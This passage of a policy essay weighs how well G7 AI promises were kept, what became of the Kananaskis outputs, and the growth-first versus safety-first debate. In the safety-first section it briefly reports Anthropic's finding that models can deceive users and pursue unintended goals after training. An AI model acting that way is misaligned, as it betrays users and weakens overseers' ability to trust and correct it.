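The average of all nine is still 92 per cent, which supports Kirton's number but doesn't make it a better measure of safety. A government can carry out the Charlevoix promise by expanding its training courses, whatever its companies do with dangerous models. The Biarritz promise was to "continue to explore", which a government can do by attending meetings. The Hiroshima promise was for ministers to start a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year. They did, and they would have scored the same 100 per cent whatever the resulting code of conduct contained.

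The table doesn't include the promises closest to AI safety, such as the Charlevoix promise to promote safety research and the Apulia promise to deepen coordination between the members' AI institutes. A high average for the promises the group did assess can't show whether members kept these safety promises.

The comparison with 78 per cent also makes the AI record look better than it should, because that figure covers the whole history of the summits and recent scores are higher for nearly every subject. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) shows that members averaged 79 per cent on the promises of 2019, 90 per cent on those of 2021 and 96 per cent on those of 2023. Members scored higher on the AI promises from the same summits, but by only four percentage points for 2021 and 2023.

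The Hiroshima promise on AI is not among the 20 that Hazra and Bisagni assessed, so the group must have scored it separately. The group sometimes returns to old summits. According to a note in Kirton's list, it assigned a Charlevoix promise on labour-market policy to an analyst in January 2025, more than six years after the summit. An analyst who chooses a promise that late may already know whether it succeeded. Favouring successful promises could raise the average score, but there is no sign that anyone did this.

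The average score is lower in a wider sample. In *G7 France*, Scott reports an average of 74 per cent for 22 promises on digital subjects, slightly below the G7's overall average. This figure also needs some caution, because Scott gives 72 per cent as the lowest score for any year and several years above 80, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 74.

The method can detect a change of policy when a promise is specific enough to break. Rudolph and MacKellar found that the overall American score for the Apulia summit fell from 95 per cent in December 2024 to 75 per cent the following May, after Donald Trump returned to office. The United States got −1 on climate adaptation but still got full marks for AI at work, probably because almost any large government will take the required four suitable actions in eleven months.

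The lowest score from Kananaskis, 31 per cent, was for a promise to draw up a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum criteria for markets. This task was much more definite than "sustain investments", and it was easier to see that members had not finished it.

### What became of the Kananaskis promises

Most of the products that the leaders promised in their 2025 AI statement now exist.

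| What the leaders promised | What appeared | When |
|---|---|---|
| A work plan on AI and energy | A plan with eight points | 31 October 2025 |
| A blueprint for AI in small firms | Policy options and case studies | December 2025 |
| A toolkit for firms that deploy AI | Published guidance | By December 2025 |
| A network of government AI experts | The G7 AI Network | By December 2025 |
| A challenge to find AI tools for government | Seven small grants | March 2026 |
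| A roadmap for expanding successful projects | A 13-page guide | March 2026 |
| A catalogue of tools to share | An online directory | By the end of March 2026 |
| Exchanges of skilled staff | A planned call for proposals | 2026 |

The G7 ministers for industry, digital affairs and technology reviewed much of this work in Montréal on 8 and 9 December 2025. In the *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), they welcomed the blueprint for AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which Canada had developed with contributions from the other members. They recommended cheaper computing power, better data sets, more training, and arrangements that let small firms buy AI licences together.

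These are sensible suggestions, but governments are free to ignore them. The ministers wrote that they "see value in" the measures on infrastructure and "encourage" many of the others. They set no target or deadline for how many firms should use AI. They discussed legal and reputational risks partly as worries that keep firms from taking full advantage of AI, but added that firms may also use it inappropriately if nobody addresses those worries.

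The G7 ministers also briefly addressed the Hiroshima AI Process, encouraging the OECD to offer guidance that would help people understand the companies' reports. Japan's vice minister for communications, Noriko Horiuchi, promoted the process as a framework for "safe, secure, and reliable AI rules", according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025). The ministers' declaration used the Kananaskis wording, which does not include "safe".

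The exchange of skilled staff had hardly begun. Canada planned to run it through existing programmes at Mitacs, an organisation that places researchers in companies. Mitacs would publish a call for proposals in 2026, partly to gauge interest.

The work on AI in government produced more, but on a small scale. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding* (2026), the seven winning proposals received up to $10,000 each, or at most $70,000 in total. The challenge was open to innovators from seven countries and the EU. The winning proposals included an easier way to fill in government forms, help with routine hospital work, and a tool to find and remove bias in official communications.

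Most of the G7 challenge's 152 proposals came from Canada, according to an update given at an AI roundtable and recorded by MPAC (2026), an Ontario public body that assesses property values. Attendees asked about the difficulties of working across countries. One grant agreement, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *G7 AI Rapid Solutions Labs* (2026), ran from 24 to 31 March 2026. A week is too short to develop much software, so the money probably worked more like a prize than like development funding.

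The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to scale AI projects in the public sector* (2026) guides officials through five stages of a project, with questions to answer at each, such as whether a suitable tool already exists. The Government of Canada counts its *G7 AI Solution Directory* and the roadmap as fulfilling the leaders' promise. The directory directs users to collections that individual governments and the EU maintain, including Canada's register of government AI systems, which is still an early version. A directory of registers might save officials some searching, but it is a modest form of the shared catalogue that the leaders described.

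The energy work plan was the most punctual result. The leaders had asked for it before the end of 2025, and the G7 (2025) energy ministers published it two months early. The International Energy Agency held workshops to help prepare it, according to the agency's *Canada 2025* (2025). The ministers promised to seek reliable power for data centres, share ways of reducing demand, use AI to manage electricity grids and explore how AI could speed up the review of energy projects. They also wanted a "worker-first approach that does not replace workforces".

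Kirton counts 21 commitments in the plan, but none has a date or a quantity. The ministers didn't estimate how much more electricity AI would need or who should pay for it. They qualified several points with the phrase "domestic priorities", which let each government keep the energy policy it already had.

The energy ministers' plan did influence later G7 texts. In May 2026, the digital ministers called for "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable" energy, repeating the plan's wording. The ambiguous word "durable" was therefore in use before France took over the presidency. The energy ministers had also planned to identify voluntary initiatives for measuring the energy and resources that AI uses, and seven months later the digital ministers referred to an overview of such initiatives.

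Effects on how people use AI are much harder to find. The Kananaskis leaders wanted the government network to ensure "measurable and real benefits", but in Montréal the ministers were still "initiating discussions" on how to measure them. A rise in AI use by small firms would not prove that the blueprint worked, because the ministers noted that such use was already "rapidly increasing". A fair test would compare firms that used the guidance with similar firms that did not, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

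### Programmes that came before the promise

Governments often count programmes they had already planned for other reasons towards a summit promise. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), presents national programmes as evidence that members are implementing the 2025 roadmap for small firms. Britain's entry includes an action plan from January 2025, five months before the summit. Germany's includes more than €3.5 billion it has invested in AI since 2018, and Japan's includes an AI law it enacted in May 2025.

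The same problem affects outside assessments. *G7 France* describes "substantial progress" by G7 governments since Kananaskis and cites InvestAI, the EU's plan to raise €200 billion. But the EU had announced InvestAI four months before the leaders met there. Spending announced after the summit may not be new either. Canada's 2025 budget provided $925.6 million for computing power and AI in public services, but $800 million of it came from funds the government had already set aside.

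These national programmes are often more specific than anything in the G7 texts. Britain wants to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, with the help of 11 large companies. Anyone will be able to check whether it has met this target, though Britain could have set the same target without a summit.

A G7 promise may still have affected a programme by protecting its budget or leading to its expansion. Dates alone are rarely enough to tell whether this happened, but they can rule out the simplest claim, that governments acted because the leaders had told them to.

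### Safety institutes, the EU's AI Act and Canada

In the clearest case of a G7 text following national policy, the leaders dropped "safe" from their formula for AI on 17 June 2025, after Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The US Commerce Department replaced the American institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in early June.

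At the Apulia summit, G7 leaders promised closer coordination between their AI safety institutes. Within a year, two members had renamed theirs, and the next summit's AI statement did not mention any of the institutes.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the two changes and the new names of the AI summits as moves in the same direction. It argues that testing for catastrophic risks before release became less prominent in public, but notes that each shift had "an independent cause". It also finds that outside testing of companies' models expanded, including testing by the British institute. The new names therefore reflect how governments wanted to present the work more than how much testing took place.

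The EU's AI Act is a less clear case because its delay came after Kananaskis. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment took effect in July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The G7's language about growth might have made the proposal easier to defend.

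But Europe had begun to change course before the leaders met in Canada. "Regulatory simplification" was already one of the five pillars of the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025. Reporting on the Kananaskis statement in June, Science|Business described a shift that had taken place, "particularly in the EU", from safety towards using AI to revive weak economies. Companies such as Mistral had been lobbying against parts of the AI Act since 2023. The same pressures more likely produced both the G7's wording and the delay, rather than one causing the other.

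Canada's own policy, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *AI strategy for the federal public service 2025-2027* (2025), also came first. The government published it on 3 March 2025, more than three months before the G7 leaders promised to speed up the use of AI in government. On the day of the leaders' statement, The Logic's *Canada wants to be the world's government AI lab* (2025) reported that Canada was trying to position itself as a leader in government AI. The G7 gave Canada partners and a larger audience for its existing policy.

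A week after the summit, on 24 June, Canada updated its directive on automated decisions by federal departments, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The leaders' statement, with its emphasis on adoption, therefore only partly reflects even the host's own policy that month. Canada's emphasis had also shifted by September 2026, when the minister who had warned against too much talk of danger was calling AI safety a key priority and proposing an international board to test models.

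### Where the G7 has had more influence

The Hiroshima reporting system is the best evidence that a summit can change what happens afterwards. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* recounts that the code of conduct grew out of the leaders' request in 2023, and that a G7 working group later urged the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD probably would not have done so if the G7 had not asked.

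Deadlines seem to help, at least in producing documents. Officials met the deadlines for both the Hiroshima package and the energy work plan. Officials can also act without one. G7 finance officials announced exercises on AI risks four months after the Évian summit asked them to discuss the subject but set no date. Still, a deadline gives officials a reason to finish before the presidency passes to another country.

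The G7's influence on shared standards is harder to prove. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found that the members' AI rules were highly compatible, but the G7 may not be the reason. The members had already adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and most of them have comparable laws on privacy and consumer protection. Japan's AI law may be an example of G7 influence, since the government describes it as following international guidelines. But Japan led the work on the Hiroshima guidelines, so the same domestic preferences may have shaped both.

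Companies respond most visibly when they have to publish specific documents, such as the Hiroshima reports and the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. Law can also make a voluntary text more attractive. Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Google agreed in July 2025 to sign it. The Hiroshima code offers no such legal advantage. There is little public evidence that any company has delayed or redesigned a model because of a G7 statement, although such decisions could easily stay private.

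Whether work continues after the host's year also depends on who runs it. Canada ran the GovAI challenge itself and closed it in March 2026, less than three months after its presidency ended. The OECD, which has permanent staff, is still collecting Hiroshima reports two presidencies after Italy's.

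## The arguments for putting growth first, safety first, or both together

People in these forums disagree about whether leaders should put growth first, safety first, or both together. Hardly anyone wants growth with no safeguards, or safeguards so strict that nobody can use AI.

### The case for growth first

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known case for putting growth first at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said European privacy law was so expensive for small firms that some blocked European users. He also distrusted large companies that ask for safety rules, because the rules might protect them from newer competitors.

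Vance accepted that AI could be dangerous. He promised to keep American AI and chips away from hostile governments, and said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He ended by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, saying that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison works for misuse but not for loss of control over AI, because a sword can't act against its holder's wishes.

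*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised Vance's speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation". This is the idea that people should be free to try a new technology without first asking a regulator.

Canada's case in 2025 focused more on helping firms compete. After the December ministers' meeting, Evan Solomon said the G7's new tools would help entrepreneurs "adopt AI, scale faster and grow productivity", according to The Quantum Insider's *Canada, G7 Advance Quantum, AI and Digital Infrastructure Cooperation in Montréal Talks* (2025). ISED lists $174 million over three years for Canadian adoption programmes.

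### How much AI might add to productivity

The most relevant estimates come from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), by Filippucci, Gal and two other OECD economists. Each estimate is the product of three quantities: how much AI improves work on a task, the share of tasks it can help with, and the share of firms that will use it in their core business.

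They base the first quantity on experiments with workers, which found gains of about 14 per cent in customer service and up to 56 per cent in coding, and settle on an average of 30 per cent. For the second, they estimate that AI can help with 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in fields such as finance and software, but only 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction.

A simplified example shows how the calculation works. Suppose AI improves work by 30 per cent on the tasks it can help with, those tasks make up 40 per cent of the economy, and serious use spreads to another 40 per cent of firms. Productivity then rises by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 5 per cent, over ten years. That is roughly half a percentage point a year. The economists do this sector by sector, in three scenarios:

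| Adoption | Past technology it follows | AI tools assumed | Productivity growth added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | Language models of 2023 | 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | The same models with extra software | 0.5 to 1 point |
| Fast | Mobile phones | The same models with extra software | 0.8 to 1.3 points |

Britain and the United States gain the most, at 0.4 to 1.3 points, and Italy and Japan gain the least, at 0.2 to 0.8. The sectors that AI can help most make up about a quarter of the American economy but about 15 per cent of the Italian and Japanese economies.

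These gains would be large for rich countries with weak growth. An extra 1.3 points a year would make output per hour about 14 per cent higher after ten years than without AI. Computers and related technology added 1 to 1.5 points a year during the American boom of the mid-1990s.

But the forecasts vary widely. Filippucci and colleagues note that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects only about 0.1 points a year, while others expect about 1 point, or much more if AI comes to surpass people at all mental work. Their own estimates may be too low because they rely on models from 2023, which are now well out of date. On the other hand, they subtract nothing for accidents or attacks. The scenarios also differ in AI tools as well as adoption, so faster adoption accounts for only part of the difference between 0.2 and 1.3 points.

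The economists recommend better internet access and data centres, more training, healthy competition, and policies that help workers and capital move between sectors. They also say the gains depend on access to the most advanced models. They do not mention relaxing safety rules.

The main weakness in the growth-first position is that leaving biological weapons out of a G7 statement doesn't help an accountant learn to use AI any faster. Vance would probably answer that talk about danger leads to regulation, which slows everyone down, but whether it does depends on the rule. Requiring tests for a handful of frontier models would have little effect on a firm that uses an older chatbot for its invoices.

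### Large firms, small firms and shallow use

The G7's focus on small firms has better support. The OECD (2026) found that 20.2 per cent of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, up from 8.7 per cent in 2023. The share was 52 per cent among large firms and 17.4 per cent among small ones.

It is less clear whether small firms are falling further behind. The International Council for Small Business's *SME AI adoption gap widens* reports that between 2023 and 2025 AI use rose from 7 to 17.5 per cent among small firms and from 30.4 to 52.1 per cent among large ones. The gap grew by about 11 percentage points, but large firms went from being more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI to about three times as likely. A minister can truthfully describe the same figures as a widening gap or as small firms catching up.

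The gap in AI use between larger and smaller firms also varies by country. ISED's *The SME AI adoption blueprint* puts it at 1.67 in the United States, 1.90 in Canada and 4.72 in Italy. These figures are apparently how many times as likely larger firms are to use AI as smaller ones.

The overall level of AI use that firms report depends heavily on the survey question. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* covers an American government survey. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms, and Entnerd's *OECD Study* covers an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms.

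| Firms surveyed | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, December 2025 to May 2026 | Use of AI | 17 to 20% |
| Firms in OECD countries, 2025 | Use of AI | 20.2% |
| Small and medium-sized firms, 2026 | At least one application that includes AI | 61% |
| Euro area firms, 2025 | Any use of AI | About 70% |
| Euro area firms, 2025 | Use the firm calls significant | 7% |

The last two rows matter most for the growth argument. The OECD economists count only regular use in a firm's core business, which is much rarer than occasional use. Most firms that have tried AI may therefore have gained little from it so far. This supports government help with training and advice, and weakens the idea that more users alone will bring prosperity.

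### The case for safety first

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement Anthropic published, he predicted that AI systems would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. If he is right, governments have only a few summits to prepare.

Amodei wanted governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans. He also wanted governments to work with outside evaluators to help measure the dangers of cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and AI acting on its own. As evidence of the danger, he cited the report that Yoshua Bengio's group of nearly 100 experts had published just before the summit, and Anthropic's own finding that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals after seemingly innocent training.

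Bengio has mostly made his case to the summits through that report, which does not recommend policies. He went further in November 2026 by backing the Paris Call through LawZero.

Others shared Amodei's disappointment. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, many civil society groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit were dismayed by the Paris one, and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was so vague. Euronews (2025) also quoted a critic who thought the summit had done too little about inequality between large technology companies and smaller countries, which a stronger text on catastrophic risk would not have addressed.

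Alongside his safety concerns, Amodei's first demand was that democracies stay ahead in AI, and he thought the economic opportunities might be greater than those of any previous technology. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts by leading AI executives and found that they commonly acknowledge risks only as a prelude to proposing more technology. Amodei went further by asking for government enforcement and outside evaluators, which would limit his own company, though readers might suspect him of the same pattern because Anthropic was building the systems he warned about.

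### What changed in 2026

In 2026, the release of Mythos and the public alarm of September gave governments events to consider as well as forecasts. Canada changed its position most visibly.

Some company heads also changed their positions, or at least committed themselves in public. The Paris Call, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, says the signatories' discussions showed agreement on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, quick results on transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation standards. OpenAI and Microsoft signed it. Anthropic did too, but it had been asking for much of this since at least the Paris summit.

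The strongest form of the safety argument is that AI development should stop, and governments have not adopted it. 春夏冬 reports that Communist members of Japan's parliament asked their government to press other countries to pause or ban developing the most advanced AI. The G7 digital ministers instead discussed in October how to manage the risks while development continues.

These events show that more governments took the danger seriously, but they are weaker evidence of how great the danger is, since governments also respond to public fear.

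### Objections to the safety case

Critics object that the forecasts are uncertain. Amodei's timetable has held up reasonably well so far, since by mid-2026 the leading models were good enough to worry finance ministers and central bankers. But the timetable covered only what AI could do and gave no probability of disaster. Very capable models might still cause little serious harm if safeguards work.

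A second objection is that acting too early can be costly. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity and a rule delays those gains by six months. Output is then about half a per cent lower for as long as the gains continue. The rule would break even if it removed a 5 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that destroys a tenth of a year's output, because 5 per cent of 10 per cent is also half a per cent. Counting deaths as well would strengthen the case for the rule. Few proposals would delay all use of AI, so most would cost much less. But if a rule did nothing to prevent the disaster, even a small cost would be wasted.

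Vance's suspicion of established companies also has some basis. Testing and legal advice cost money whatever a firm's size, so they take a larger share of a small firm's budget. Several of the largest developers did ask for common standards at Évian. In *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, Li (2026) worries that American strategic interests increasingly shape the rules these companies want the world to adopt.

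But the companies' positions don't consistently follow their size. Small firms such as Synthesia and Black Forest Labs signed the Paris Call, while Meta did not. The signatories also agreed that responsibility should depend on a company's role, so a firm that only uses a model would have lighter duties than its developer. This would protect most small businesses, but not a new company trying to build a frontier model, the kind of competitor established developers have most reason to fear.

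### Does trust lead to adoption?

G7 texts offer a way to avoid choosing between growth and safety. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers affirmed that secure, responsible and trustworthy AI "serves as a foundation for accelerating innovation, trust, and adoption". This is partly circular, because it means that trustworthy AI leads to trust. Its useful claim is that safeguards make people more willing to use AI.

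The ministers cited no survey or experiment to support this. A good test would be to offer similar firms the same AI tool, with an independent safety audit for only some of them, and compare how many in each group were using it a year later. The surveys of firms provide only indirect, mixed evidence.

Distrust does not seem to have stopped firms from starting to use AI. Their use of it more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, although the first Hiroshima reports appeared only in April 2025 and the EU had not yet applied its rules for high-risk systems. Researchers tend to name practical obstacles to adoption. The Cyprus Mail headline cites skills shortages. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium‑sized enterprises*, a paper for the G7, says small firms need connectivity, data and computing power, skills and finance.

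Trust could matter more at the next stage. A firm needs little reassurance before it lets AI draft an email, but much more before it lets AI handle patients' records or decide who gets a loan. That might help explain why so few euro area firms call their use of AI significant, although a lack of skills could explain it equally well. The G7's *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) notes that trials and gradual introduction can both reduce risks and help a firm expand its use of AI.

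European experience also counts against the claim that regulation prevents adoption. According to the OECD, more than 35 per cent of firms use AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, all of which apply the EU privacy law that Vance criticised. High adoption is therefore possible under strict privacy rules, though these figures don't show that the law raised AI use, since the three countries also have good digital infrastructure and skilled workers.

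The argument from trust depends on whom a safeguard protects. A hospital will pay for an AI system that keeps its records private and makes few mistakes, because the hospital suffers if the system fails. It gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a virus. That safeguard mostly protects people who are not customers, so customer demand will not produce enough of it.

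Investors might provide some of the missing pressure. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, on the OECD's AI website, reports that investors are beginning to treat trustworthiness as material to a business. But they will care about harm to outsiders mainly if the developer has to pay for it, through lawsuits or lost sales.

Trust is therefore a good argument for privacy, reliability and clear legal responsibility, the kind of safeguards that made up much of the Charlevoix text. Governments have to justify work on weapons or loss of control by the harm it prevents, because trust is a poor argument for it.

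### Where the two aims conflict

If one company spends two months testing a model before release and its rival does not, the careful company may lose customers. A rule requiring both to test would remove this disadvantage, but a G7 rule would not apply in China. Delaying release can also reduce safety, because banks can't use a model like Mythos for defence while it is being tested.

Openness is a harder case. G7 ministers like open models because small firms can adapt them cheaply, and in May 2026 they called openness "a cornerstone of technological leadership and innovation". A country with its own copy of a model also doesn't have to worry about a foreign government switching it off. And outside researchers can examine an open model more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website.

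A developer that publishes its model weights can't take them back. Anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't fix copies others already have. The Hiroshima code tells companies to protect their weights from theft for much the same reason. A G7 member that wants both strict protection of weights and more open models has to say which models should be open.

Most small firms do not need the most dangerous capabilities, so one possible answer is to encourage open models below an agreed level of capability and require more caution above it. In December 2025 the ministers said only that open models should be "responsibly managed and appropriately maintained". In May they mentioned "the management of possible risks" but did not say where the limit should be. Setting a limit would require the kind of shared threshold that ministers in Seoul planned but later summits dropped.

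### What the sides disagree about

Much of the dispute depends on how likely severe harm is and how soon it might come. Someone who expects no severe danger for decades can reasonably wait for better evidence, but someone who expects it within a few years has to allow for the slow pace of diplomacy. Neither Vance nor Amodei gave a numerical probability in Paris, though both feared irreversible losses. Vance thought that holding AI back would alter the future of the project that the American founders began, while Amodei warned of catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

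The G7's promises on both safety and growth are non-binding, so people who agree about the danger of AI may still doubt that the G7 can reduce it. However, firms already have their own reasons to adopt AI, and their use of it was rising quickly before the Kananaskis summit, while developers have weaker reasons to pay to protect third parties. Joint work by governments may therefore do more to reduce severe risks than to increase adoption, even without the power to compel anyone. According to 春夏冬, the October chair's statement stresses the G7's "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries on frontier models. That role is most useful for sharing tests and warnings, and it does not extend to Chinese developers.

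The sides also differ over whether attention at a summit is scarce. Vance implied that it is when he said "focus matters", as did Amodei when he asked for his three subjects to be "at the top of the agenda". Space in the text is rarely the problem, as the Seoul ministers' long statement showed. Leaders' time is much scarcer, and AI got a single working lunch at Évian. Willingness to compromise is also limited, as France found over the environment in spring 2026. Vance's point is therefore somewhat persuasive for leaders' meetings, but much less so for working groups, where some officials can help small firms while others compare safety tests.
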